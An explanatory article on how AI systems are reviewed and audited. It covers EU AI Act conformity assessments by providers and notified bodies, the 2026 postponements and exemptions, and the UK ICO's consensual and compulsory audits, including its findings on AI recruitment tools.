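# Non-binding reviews and formal audits of deployed AI systems

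## What makes a review of an AI system formal or non-binding?

A review of an AI system examines what the system does, how it was built, or whether it complies with a law or a standard. Regulators, software companies, hired consultants and academic researchers all review systems that are already in use. Some reviews leave the organisation free to ignore the result, while others are backed by law, with criteria fixed in advance and legal consequences for failure. The most developed example of a legally backed review is the European Union's conformity assessment, which determines whether an AI system meets the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The Act requires this assessment for "high-risk" systems, but most of it is not yet in effect, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for those systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

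Software that scores CVs and ranks job applicants for recruiters could face almost every kind of review. Suppose its maker sells it to employers in London, Paris and New York. The maker's own staff might check whether women and men with similar CVs get similar scores. A consultancy might repeat the check for a fee. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), could ask to audit the company, and could require an audit if the company refused. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using such a tool unless an independent auditor has recently tested it for bias. From December 2027, a new tool of this kind will need a conformity assessment before it goes on sale in France. A journalist could also test the tool, outside all these procedures, by sending in matched fake applications.

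### Who takes part

The company that develops the tool and sells it under its own name is the provider, and an employer that uses it to shortlist candidates is the deployer. These terms come from the European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the AI Act. An employer that builds a ranking tool for its own use, under its own name, is both a provider and a deployer.

Supervisory bodies are public authorities with the power to act on a finding, which is a specific conclusion about a fault, a risk or a failure to comply. They include data protection regulators such as the ICO, which look at what happens to people's personal information, and market surveillance authorities, which check products already on the EU market and can order their correction or withdrawal.

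A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a state has designated to carry out conformity assessments under EU law. It can refuse or withdraw its own certificate, but it has no general power to order a product off the market. A contracted assessor, such as the consultancy in the example, has even less authority because its access to the system comes from its agreement with the client.

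### Two senses of "binding"

People call a review binding because the organisation must undergo it or because the organisation must act on the result, and either can be true without the other.

| Review | Must the organisation undergo it? | Does the result oblige it to act? |
|---|---|---|
| Consensual audit by the ICO | No | No; it may reject any recommendation |
| Compulsory audit by the ICO | Yes, subject to appeal | Not by itself; the ICO has to take a separate enforcement decision |
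| Conformity assessment by internal control | Yes, for most uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, from December 2027 | Yes; a system that falls short may not go on the market, but the provider is the judge |
| Conformity assessment by a notified body | Yes, for some biometric systems and some regulated products | Yes; without the certificate the provider may not sell the system |
| New York City's bias audit | Yes, if an employer wants to use the tool | No; the law sets no pass mark |
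| Developer's own review | No | No, unless a contract or another law adds a duty |

The two British audits rely on related powers in the Data Protection Act 2018. *Consensual audits* (2018), section 129 of the Act, lets the regulator assess whether an organisation follows "good practice" with personal data, if the organisation agrees. The regulator must then tell the organisation the results, but the section places no further duty on either.

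Under section 146 of the Data Protection Act 2018, the regulator (called "the Commission" in the Act since 30 September 2026) can serve an assessment notice without the organisation's agreement. The notice is a written order to let the regulator assess whether the organisation complies with data protection law. It can require entry to premises, copies of documents, explanations of equipment and a chance to watch personal data being processed. Only employees who are willing can be interviewed. An appeal suspends the notice unless the regulator gives reasons for urgency. The section doesn't oblige the organisation to adopt the regulator's conclusions, so an order to change the ranking tool would require a further decision under other powers.

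A formal audit is an examination, against set criteria, that the law requires or that an authority imposes under its legal powers. A non-binding review is one whose result creates no legal duty by itself, whoever carries it out. An examination can be both, as the ICO's compulsory audit and New York's bias audit are.

Conformity assessment is binding in both senses, but it does not always involve an outside assessor. Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI in eight numbered points. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, providers of systems under points 2 to 8 follow internal control, which means they carry out the assessment themselves, without an outside assessor known as a notified body. An online guide, *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, places employment systems in that group, so the maker of the ranking tool will decide whether its own tool passes. *Can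 AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) includes hiring systems among those that notified bodies evaluate before deployment, which contradicts Article 43. The Commission can later move such systems to the notified-body route, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

A non-binding recommendation can also rest on a binding law. In November 2024 the ICO (2024) reported on consensual audits of several companies that make AI recruitment tools. It had made almost 300 recommendations, including that the companies clearly explain to candidates how the tool will use their information. The companies accepted all of them at least in part, but were free to refuse. But the duty to be transparent with candidates comes from data protection law and already applied to these companies. A company that refuses a recommendation of this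 kind keeps whatever legal exposure it already had, and the regulator now knows about it. Refusing a recommendation that rests only on good practice carries no such risk.

### First, second and third parties

*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) sorts reviews by the reviewer's ties to the developer. In a first-party review, the developer examines its own system. In a second-party review, a contractor examines it for the developer, as the consultancy does in the hiring example. A third-party review comes from someone with no contractual relationship to the developer, such as a regulator, a university researcher, a journalist or a civil society group. Second-party reviewers may cater to the client who pays them, which Hartmann and colleagues call "audit washing".

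*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines a third party more broadly, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. This includes a paid consultancy and arguably another department of the same company. The AI Act also classes the work of notified bodies as third-party assessment, even though the provider may choose the notified body and pays its fee. (The provider has no choice if police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use a biometric system, because the market surveillance authority then acts as the notified body.) Read literally, the definition in Hartmann and colleagues would make a notified body under contract a second party. However, a national authority designates and monitors notified bodies, which distinguishes them from ordinary consultancies.

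So the phrase "third-party review" is not informative until one knows who chose the reviewer and who paid.

### Criteria, qualifications, money and publication

Reviews with the same legal force can still differ in other ways, such as their criteria. In its undated *A Guide to ICO Audit*, the ICO says it agrees the scope of an AI audit with the organisation beforehand, from a list that includes statistical accuracy, discrimination and human review. The AI Act sets its requirements in the text, so an organisation can't negotiate them. Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards, are meant to supply the detail, and a system that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The EU gave their late arrival as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

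Requirements for assessors range from strict to none. A notified body must be designated, and under the 2026 amendments its designation covers only particular types of AI system, with separate codes for emotion recognition, systems that process text and generative AI. The ICO gives its auditors internal audit training, and they may then work towards a recognised information security qualification. A developer can choose anyone to carry out its own review.

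The ICO does not charge for audits, but since 5 February 2026 an assessment notice can require the organisation to commission and pay for a report from an approved person. The provider also pays for a conformity assessment by a notified body, so the party under review pays the reviewer in a compulsory procedure as well as in voluntary ones.

The public usually sees little of a review. The ICO publishes an executive summary but not the detailed findings. New York's law requires a public summary of the bias audit. Verma and colleagues note that the results of internal audits rarely reach outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers companies that build the most advanced models, describes a compromise in which the board may get the full report and everyone else gets a redacted or summarised version.

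### Before release and in use

A conformity assessment happens before a product goes on the market. The provider repeats it after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. If the ranking tool keeps learning from new data, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start do not count as substantial modifications. Between assessments, the Act relies partly on post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects information from the system's use and checks it for anything that needs correcting.

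The ICO, New York's auditors and outside researchers can all examine a tool that employers already use. They can therefore check how people use it, such as whether recruiters at a particular employer ever look past the first ten names. A test before release can compare scores on a stored set of CVs, but it can't show this. However, waiting until a tool is in use means that its errors affect real applicants in the meantime, and Verma and colleagues add that fixing a deployed system can take a long time.

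### What writers mean by "audit"

Published work on AI uses the word "audit" for many of these activities, with conflicting meanings. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and analysed the 58 that dealt with audits of how AI systems fit together with other components and their surroundings. Fewer than half of the 58 used the word "auditor". Most described no external, independent auditor, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues conclude that much of what these documents call auditing is closer to evaluation. The sample covers one part of the field and nearly two-thirds of the documents are proposals, so it is better evidence of how researchers use the word than of what practising auditors do.

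Part of the confusion comes from the history of the word "audit". Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier work that traces "audit studies" to government economists who wanted to detect racial discrimination in housing. The journalist with the fake applications is doing an audit in that sense, without a standard to check against or anyone's permission. Another tradition follows financial accounting, where an auditor verifies records.

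Sources disagree on whether an audit must be independent. *Audit Cards* (2025) uses "audit" for any formalised evaluation that an organisation carries out systematically, including a developer's evaluation of its own model. Verma and colleagues define an audit as independent but also describe internal audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* requires a qualified party and systematic evidence for an audit, and uses "assessment" for everything else, however informal.

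Writers also differ on the purpose and timing of an audit. Kim and colleagues associate audits with compliance and with outcomes after deployment. They prefer "assurance" for a review that also covers how the system is built, continues throughout its life and aims to improve it. The ICO describes its audits as "positive and educative", so a consensual ICO audit would be closer to assurance in these terms. In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) defined an audit more broadly, as any structured check of behaviour against principles, rules or norms. They therefore read the first draft of the AI Act as a plan for a Europe-wide auditing system, although the draft seldom used the word.

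A review is any examination of a system, including an informal one. An audit is a systematic review that compares evidence with stated criteria. A conformity assessment is narrower still. Article 3 of the Act defines it as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the Act's requirements. Either the provider or an outside body may carry it out, depending on the system.

Certification is an outside body's formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. Article 3 lists it among a conformity assessment body's activities but does not define it. Internal control involves no certification, but the maker of the ranking tool will still put the CE marking on its product, because the marking is the provider's own indication that the system conforms. An employer in Paris who sees the marking on a hiring tool in 2028 cannot infer from it that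 anyone outside the company has examined the tool.

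## How does a formal conformity assessment work, and does it reach systems already in use?

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a high-risk system goes through one of three procedures before release. The provider checks the system itself, a notified body checks it, or the provider follows the procedure in an existing product law, such as the one on medical devices. A system already in use needs a new assessment only if it changes or its certificate expires, although market surveillance authorities can investigate it.

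| Procedure | Systems it covers | Who assesses | Certificate | Duty starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal control (Annex VI) | Most listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring; biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider | None | 2 December 2027 |
| Notified body (Annex VII) | Other biometric systems | A notified body | Valid for up to four years | 2 December 2027 |
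| Existing product law | AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and eight other product groups | Usually a notified body | Valid for up to five years, if a notified body is involved | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's 2026 amendments postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set out what their providers must do. Article 43, which covers conformity assessments, is in Section 5 and has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it has no practical effect until the postponed sections apply. No provider has yet had to complete one of these assessments, so there is no record of how they work.

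### Which systems count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, or because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check.

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it has no material influence on decisions. The system must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepare material for an assessment. Software that only converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify. The CV-ranking tool would not, because it scores applicants on their work history, which is profiling, and a system that profiles people is always high-risk.

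The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. Before release, it must write down its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database, most of which is public. Since the 2026 amendments, the entry no longer has to summarise the provider's grounds or list the countries where the system is on sale, though it still names the condition the provider relies on. Authorities can ask for the full reasoning, but a rejected applicant who looks up the tool won't find that reasoning in the database.

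A market surveillance authority that doubts the exemption can evaluate the system under Article 80 and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those rules.

### Internal control of a CV-ranking tool

The ranking tool falls under point 4 of Annex III, on employment, so its provider follows internal control. Annex VI reduces this to three checks:

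1. The provider checks that its quality management system meets Article 17. This is the set of written policies and procedures by which the company designs, tests and monitors its products. It must cover data management, testing, incident reporting and staff responsibilities, among other things.
2. The provider examines the tool's technical documentation and decides whether the tool meets Articles 8 to 15. These articles cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, instructions for deployers, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
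3. The provider checks that its actual development process, and its monitoring of the tool after release, match the documentation.

In the second check, the maker would use its records of the training data to check whether the data meets the requirement to be relevant and sufficiently representative. It would also check that recruiters can disregard or override a ranking. Many of these criteria leave room for judgement. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and no article sets a maximum gap between the scores of men and women.

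If the provider is satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, which identifies the tool and states that it meets the Act's requirements. Signing makes the provider legally responsible for that statement, and the provider must keep the declaration for ten years. After signing, the provider adds the CE marking, which can be digital for software, and registers the tool in the EU database.

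Smaller companies can use a simplified form for the technical documentation. The 2026 amendments extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise.

Under the Annex VI procedure, no outsider sees the documentation unless an authority asks for it, and there is no certificate that could expire. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for Germany's national accreditation body but wrote in their own names, criticise this in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They note that Annex VI requires only a one-time check of the quality management system, with no equivalent of a notified body's follow-up audits. Article 72 still requires the provider to monitor the tool after release, but the provider does this itself too.

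### A notified body's assessment of a biometric system

Suppose a company sells cameras and software that compare the faces of people entering a stadium with a list of banned supporters, and that data protection law permits this use. This is remote biometric identification, which falls under point 1 of Annex III. (A gate that only confirms that a ticket holder is the person they claim to be does not.)

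Under Article 43(1), a provider that has applied harmonised standards in full can choose between two procedures, internal control and assessment by a notified body. A provider has the same choice if it has applied common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. The provider must use a notified body if there are no harmonised standards or common specifications, if it applied a standard only in part, or if it did not apply common specifications that were available. If the EU has accepted a standard with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body for the restricted part.

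The amount of outside scrutiny therefore depends on more than risk. Two companies could sell equally accurate systems for the same stadium, and only the one that departed from a standard would need to have its system assessed by a notified body. The provider is also the first to judge whether it has applied the standard in full.

Under Annex VII, the notified body's assessment runs as follows:

1. The provider applies to one notified body and declares that it has not made the same application to another. It submits its technical documentation and a description of its quality management system.
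2. The notified body assesses the quality management system against Article 17 and gives the provider a reasoned decision.
3. The notified body examines the documentation for the particular system. It can demand more evidence, and it runs its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it.
4. If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system and sets out any conditions. Otherwise it refuses and gives its reasons. If the fault lies in the training data, the provider has to retrain the system before it applies again.
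5. The provider signs the declaration of conformity, registers the system and adds the CE marking, followed by the notified body's identification number.

Buyers can tell from the number that an outside body took part. The marking on the ranking tool will not have one.

Article 44 of the EU AI Act limits the certificate for an Annex III system to four years. The notified body can extend it repeatedly, by up to four years each time, after a reassessment. While the certificate is valid, the notified body periodically audits whether the provider still follows its approved quality management system, and it may retest the AI system. Annex VII does not specify how often the audits must happen.

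The provider must also tell the notified body about planned changes that could affect compliance. The notified body decides whether the changes need a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. If it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem by a set deadline. The provider can appeal.

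Since the 2026 amendments, some large companies can no longer choose their own notified body. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, is now responsible for outside assessments of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission delegates the work to a notified body, and the provider pays the fee. So if the developer of a large AI model built the stadium system on that model, it would apply to the Commission. A smaller company using someone else's model would still choose its own notified body.

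### Standards and notified bodies in late 2026

The standards and the notified bodies are not ready yet. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards for the AI Act. Their original deadline was April 2025, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU, and the Commission later moved it to August 2026.

On 30 July 2026, CEN-CENELEC announced the first of these standards, EN 18286 on quality management, in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*. A standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the European Commission has reviewed it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports in *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* that EN 18286 passed that stage and became applicable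 on 14 October 2026.

That standard covers the provider's procedures under Article 17, so complying with it can't show that the stadium system recognises faces accurately or that the ranking tool's training data are representative. The standard on risk management was still a draft out for comment when CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) appeared in May. Every provider of a new biometric identification system will need a notified body unless standards for Articles 8 to 15 are in place by December 2027 or the Commission adopts common specifications.

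Article 43(2) assigns hiring tools to internal control whether or not standards exist. Without standards, providers of these tools would have to interpret the Act's requirements themselves.

Two large certification companies are preparing to assess biometric AI systems. DEKRA announced in 2026 that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for this work, and said it was the first body to be accredited. BSI (2026) obtained a temporary accreditation from the same council on 24 March. Accreditation confirms that an assessor is competent, but a national authority must still designate the company before it can act as a notified body. The EU gave delays in setting up the national authorities as another reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

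### AI in products that already have safety rules

Software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans is a medical device, and EU law already requires a notified body to assess it. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the notified body also checks the Act's requirements during the medical-device procedure, so the manufacturer goes through a single assessment.

Annex VII of the AI Act sets no deadlines for notified bodies, but medical-device law now does. The Mondaq article *EU implements new rules on uniform procedural requirements for notified body assessments* gives maximums of 30 days to review an application and sign a contract, and 120 days to audit the quality management system.

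This procedure covers the products in Section A of the Act's Annex I. It takes priority if a system also appears in Annex III, so a medical device that reads patients' emotions from their faces would follow medical-device law. Machinery left Section A in July 2026. The Commission must instead write matching AI requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Medical devices remain in Section A, although the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify medical-device law and change the Annex I list.

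Notified bodies for these products can assess AI before they are designated under the AI Act, provided an authority has already checked their independence and their competence in AI. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. According to the recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of the regulation), this power lasts 18 months, so it would end six months before the product duties begin. The article itself sets only the deadline for applying.

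#### What the accreditation experts found

Product laws offer many conformity assessment procedures. Jacobs and colleagues matched every procedure in the laws then listed in Section A with the products that can use it. They found that the AI Act's notified-body procedure closely resembles module H1, a standard EU procedure that combines an audit of quality management with an examination of the design. Few of the product laws offer module H1, and many let a manufacturer choose a procedure with no audit of quality management. For some toys, for example, a notified body examines a specimen, and the manufacturer then makes sure that the toys it produces match that specimen.

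A single inspection may be enough for a toy whose design is fixed. Jacobs and colleagues argue that it is inconclusive for an AI system that keeps learning, or whose behaviour is hard to predict, because it cannot show how the system will behave later. For instance, a system can become more biased if its outputs influence the data it learns from. The assessor therefore needs to know how the company detects and handles such changes, and to check over time that it does.

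The amended Article 43(3) largely addresses this criticism. It requires an assessment of the quality management system in addition to the product procedure, and applies the parts of Annex VII that cover later audits. Jacobs and colleagues had also warned about the Commission's draft of the amendment, which dropped the rules on examining and testing the AI system itself. Under that draft, some manufacturers would have had their organisation audited without any test of the product. The final regulation, adopted nine days before their article appeared, kept those rules.

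Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. The amended article keeps this option if the manufacturer also applies standards covering all of Articles 8 to 15. It is unclear who would then assess the quality management system, because the relevant parts of Annex VII are written on the assumption that a notified body is involved.

#### Safety components that escape the rules

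The study's other main criticism still applies. An AI safety component is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if its product needs a third-party assessment. If the product law lets the manufacturer assess the product without a third party, the AI inside it is not high-risk, however serious the consequences of a failure. It is then exempt from the conformity assessment and the rules on data, human oversight and accuracy.

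Jacobs and colleagues give the example of medical-device law, which exempts most custom-made devices from third-party assessment, even in the highest risk class, unless they are implants. The exemption could include custom-made software that informs treatment decisions, where a mistake could kill the patient. They think legislators probably did not intend this gap and call for an urgent correction. They mapped legal texts and did not survey products on sale, so they can't tell how many such systems exist.

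The 2026 amendments left the gap open and in some respects narrowed the high-risk category further. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. AI inside a product is also no longer high-risk just because the product needs a third-party assessment for reasons other than health and safety, such as interference with radio signals.

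The amendments did help with a related problem. If a manufacturer can avoid a notified body by following standards, it is debatable whether the law "requires" a third-party assessment, and so whether the AI counts as high-risk. A strict reading suggests it does not. Jacobs and colleagues argued that it does, because otherwise the Act's special conditions for these manufacturers would have no purpose. The amended Article 43(3) supports them, since it confirms that makers of high-risk products can still follow standards instead of using a notified body.

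### When a change triggers a new assessment

Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the modified system stays with its current deployer and the provider sells no further copies. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the definition of "substantial modification" has not changed.

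If the maker of the ranking tool replaces the model that scores CVs and the error rates change, the tool will probably need a new assessment. If the maker adapts the tool to choose employees for redundancy, the maker has to assess it again because its intended purpose has changed.

The definition covers only changes to the system itself. If applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots, the tool's rankings may become much less reliable, but this does not trigger a new assessment. The Act relies on the provider to notice the problem through its own monitoring.

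The notified body decides whether a change to the certified stadium system is substantial. The provider of the ranking tool makes that decision itself, and an authority would have to investigate to find out whether the decision was right.

A deployer can also take over the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. Under Article 25, this happens when an employer substantially modifies the ranking tool or turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants. The original provider must then supply documentation, describe known limitations and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

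In exceptional cases, a system can enter use before its assessment is complete. Article 46 lets a market surveillance authority allow this for a limited time, for reasons such as public security or the protection of life. In urgent cases, the police can start using a system and request permission during or after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results.

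### Systems sold before the duties begin

Most high-risk systems now in use will not need a conformity assessment. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system released before the relevant start date (in December 2027 or August 2028) only if its design changes significantly after that date.

According to a recital in the European Union's amending regulation, the exemption applies to a "type and model". Once a provider has lawfully released one unit, it can keep selling others without certification as long as the design stays the same. If the ranking tool's maker signs up its first private employer in November 2027, it could sell the same version to other private employers in 2030 without ever assessing it.

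This rule suits products such as lifts, which leave a factory as separate units. It is harder to apply to online software that its maker updates every week, because neither the article nor the recital makes clear whether many small updates can add up to a significant change. Under a recital in the original Act, "significant change" is equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", but the definition of a substantial modification refers to what the provider planned in the first conformity assessment, and an older system never had one.

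The exemption may also discourage improvements. A provider that wants to keep it has a reason to avoid a major redesign, including one that would make the tool fairer.

Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. A tool that ranks job applicants for a city council therefore has a deadline, although the same tool may have none in a private company. AI components of the EU's large databases for borders, migration and policing must comply by 31 December 2030 if they entered use before 2 August 2027.

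### What authorities can do after release

Market surveillance authorities can act before a system's certificate expires. Under Article 79, an authority that has sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the company to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country. The measure counts as justified if neither the Commission nor another member state objects within three months.

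Under Article 82, the authority can require further measures for a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. Jacobs and colleagues add that the CE marking does not protect a provider from claims for damage caused by a defective product. If a fault is purely formal, such as a missing marking or declaration, Article 83 lets the provider correct it before the authority restricts the product.

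A provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, including small mid-caps since the 2026 amendments, the limit is the lower of the two.

The AI Office alone supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as those within very large platforms and search engines. It therefore supervises the ranking tool if the model's developer builds it, but a national authority does if a small company builds it on another firm's model. The AI Office can inspect business premises, order a company to explain its system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover if the company refuses to cooperate. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months.

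The market surveillance rules took effect on 2 August 2026, more than a year before the first high-risk duties, but they may be of little use against older systems. Read literally, Article 111(2) exempts the companies behind an unchanged older system from everything in the Act except its list of prohibited practices. An authority would then have to use other laws, such as those on data protection or workplace discrimination, to challenge an older ranking tool at a private employer.

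## What does a regulator do when it reviews a deployed system by consent?

In a consensual audit, the ICO's staff read an organisation's documents, interview the people who run the system, rate the organisation's procedures and recommend changes. The ICO has audited AI recruitment tools and police facial recognition this way, and the organisations accepted every recommendation at least in part. There is much less evidence about how many of the recommended changes they made.

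### From invitation to follow-up

Suppose the ICO is considering an audit of the company that makes the CV-ranking tool. According to its guide to AI audits, the ICO chooses organisations by risk, using complaints, reported data breaches, press coverage and whistleblowers' reports. A company can also volunteer, but the ICO will weigh the risk of the company's work against its own available staff.

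The ICO and the system's maker first hold an introductory meeting to agree the dates and scope. A few days later, the ICO confirms both in a letter of engagement. The maker has a say in what the auditors examine, but every audit covers some general matters, such as the company's governance structure. One organisation audited in 2022–23 complained to the ICO that it had wanted more flexibility over the scope.

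The ICO then asks for documents. These could include the tool's technical specification, the maker's agreements with employers, staff training material and its data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which is a written analysis of the risks that a use of personal data creates for people. The auditors read them in advance to decide what to look into.

The audit itself usually takes three to five days, much of it by video call. The company schedules the interviews in consultation with the auditors, who speak mainly to key staff and technical experts. The auditors also watch staff carry out procedures, look at examples of how the system handles personal data and sometimes test the company's controls. They raise any concerns at the end of each day so that the company can look for further evidence before the audit ends. In 2022–23 the ICO completed 71 audits of all kinds, which involved about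 1,280 hours of interviews, or roughly 18 hours per audit.

The company normally receives a draft report 10 to 15 working days later. It gives each area of the scope one of four ratings, which the ICO (2023) defined in a report on its audits of police forces and other criminal justice agencies:

| Rating | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| High assurance | Limited scope for improvement |
| Reasonable assurance | Some scope for improvement |
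| Limited assurance | Considerable scope for improvement |
| Very limited assurance | A substantial risk that the organisation will not comply with the law |

These ratings describe the organisation's procedures. Elsewhere in auditing, "limited assurance" means that the auditor did less checking than for "reasonable assurance". A company could therefore receive a "limited" rating from the ICO after a thorough examination.

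Each recommendation also has a priority, from low to urgent. An urgent recommendation addresses a clear and immediate risk to the company's ability to comply with data protection law. The company must accept, partly accept or reject each recommendation, and write an action plan that sets out who will do the work, how and when. The ICO then issues the final report.

In the police programme, the follow-up typically came six to 12 months after the report. Each organisation marked its own actions as complete, in progress or not started. The ICO asked for documents to support the answers on urgent and high-priority recommendations, but only for a written comment on the rest. This kind of follow-up can more easily show that a force has written a new policy than that officers follow it.

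The ICO warns that an inspection of three to five days "cannot be deemed to be conclusive" when a system processes a substantial volume of personal data.

### When the ICO can use compulsion

The ICO's *Assessment Notice Audit Process Manual* reserves assessment notices, which make an audit compulsory, for organisations that use data in high-risk ways or repeatedly fail to comply. These cases usually come from the ICO's complaints or investigations teams. A high-risk company that declines a voluntary audit could still receive a notice, although declining is not in itself a ground for one.

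The ICO would need to issue an enforcement notice to make the company change its tool. These notices order an organisation to take certain steps or stop certain activities, and the ICO can issue one after either kind of audit. The ICO says it uses its enforcement powers on "the rare occasion" that an audit uncovers serious non-compliance, so agreeing to an audit does not give a company immunity for what the auditors find.

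The ICO also considers whether to use its formal enforcement powers if a follow-up shows too little improvement. Rejecting even a lower-priority recommendation could count against an organisation if it later suffers a data breach.

A company's reasons to cooperate depend partly on whether it expects the ICO to carry out these threats. Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024/25*, pointed out that the ICO had issued no enforcement notices that year under the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, and saw this as part of a systematic move away from adequate enforcement. The ICO has since used its formal powers in a case about a data leak, though not an AI audit. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak*, reported that it gave London's Metropolitan Police a reprimand and an enforcement notice over privacy failings linked to Auror,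 a crime-reporting platform.

### The recruitment audits of 2023–24

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited companies that develop or supply AI recruitment tools. Its report, *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), covers tools that search for candidates, score CVs, predict how interested someone is in a job, or assess applicants through games and interviews. It excludes tools that process biometric data, such as software that detects emotions in video interviews, and tools that use generative AI. The results therefore can't be applied to an employer who asks a chatbot to compare CVs.

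The auditors examined the same ten areas at every company to identify common problems. Four concerned the AI: training and testing data, accuracy and bias, human review of outputs, and trade-offs between privacy and other aims. The other six would apply to almost any organisation that handles personal data. They were privacy management, the amount of data collected and its uses, relationships with other companies, security, transparency, and data protection impact assessments (DPIAs).

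#### What the auditors found

Some tools had a search function that let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed people's gender or ethnicity, often from their names. Several providers did this to check their tools for bias, but the ICO found that the guesses were not accurate enough for that purpose. Data protection law also treats such guesses as sensitive data, even if they are wrong, and a company needs an additional legal justification to process them. Providers often had none, so even guesses made to prevent discrimination could break the law. Candidates frequently did not know about the practice.

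Some companies had copied information from millions of profiles on social media and job networking sites to build databases of potential candidates. One told people that it kept their profiles for a year, but it restarted the year whenever it updated a profile, so it kept most of the database indefinitely. The same company had tried to separate its training and testing data, but the auditors could not see how it kept them apart. A tool tested on profiles it learned from may appear more accurate than it will be with new applicants.

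Several providers also wrongly described themselves as processors, which handle personal data only on a client's instructions. The ICO considered them controllers, which decide why and how to use the data and bear more of the legal responsibility. Some had tried to pass all responsibility to recruiters, usually through vague contracts.

The results on accuracy were better. Most providers tested their tools before launch and repeated the tests at least periodically. To check for bias, many used the "four-fifths rule", which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of that of the group with the highest rate. For example, if a tool shortlists half of the men, it must shortlist at least 40% of the women.

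One provider had launched a tool without a planned accuracy test because it believed the tool was "at least better than random". The ICO did not treat this as a failure in itself, because the tool gave only indicative grades in very limited areas and trained recruiters could correct them. It said the same standard would usually be too low for a tool that makes decisions without human involvement. The ICO judged accuracy by how employers used the tool, and the providers mostly set their own numerical targets.

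#### How the companies responded

The auditors made 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. Companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and the rest in part. They scored the audits 9.7 out of 10 for improving their understanding of the privacy risks in their tools and 9.0 for helping to reduce those risks. These scores are the companies' own opinions and do not measure whether applicants benefited.

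The ICO followed up only with companies where significant risks or breaches of the law remained. It reviewed their progress and supporting evidence, and confirmed that they had "undertaken work towards implementing the recommendations". This does not mean they had finished. A company that had started redesigning a discriminatory search filter would meet this description even if recruiters could still use the filter.

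### What employers told the ICO

The ICO had planned to audit both the providers and the users of AI recruitment tools, but the report on the 2023–24 audits covered only providers. Providers' staff can explain how a tool should work but may not know what each employer does with it.

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, covers the employers. More than 30 of them spoke to the regulator voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO says this was "not an audit or investigation", so it was even less formal than a consensual audit.

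The ICO's main finding was that many employers who use automated recruitment probably make some decisions with no meaningful human involvement. UK data protection law requires extra safeguards for such decisions if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The ICO concluded that employers needed more safeguards than they seemed to have. It also told them to explain automated decisions to candidates more clearly and to do more to monitor fairness and bias.

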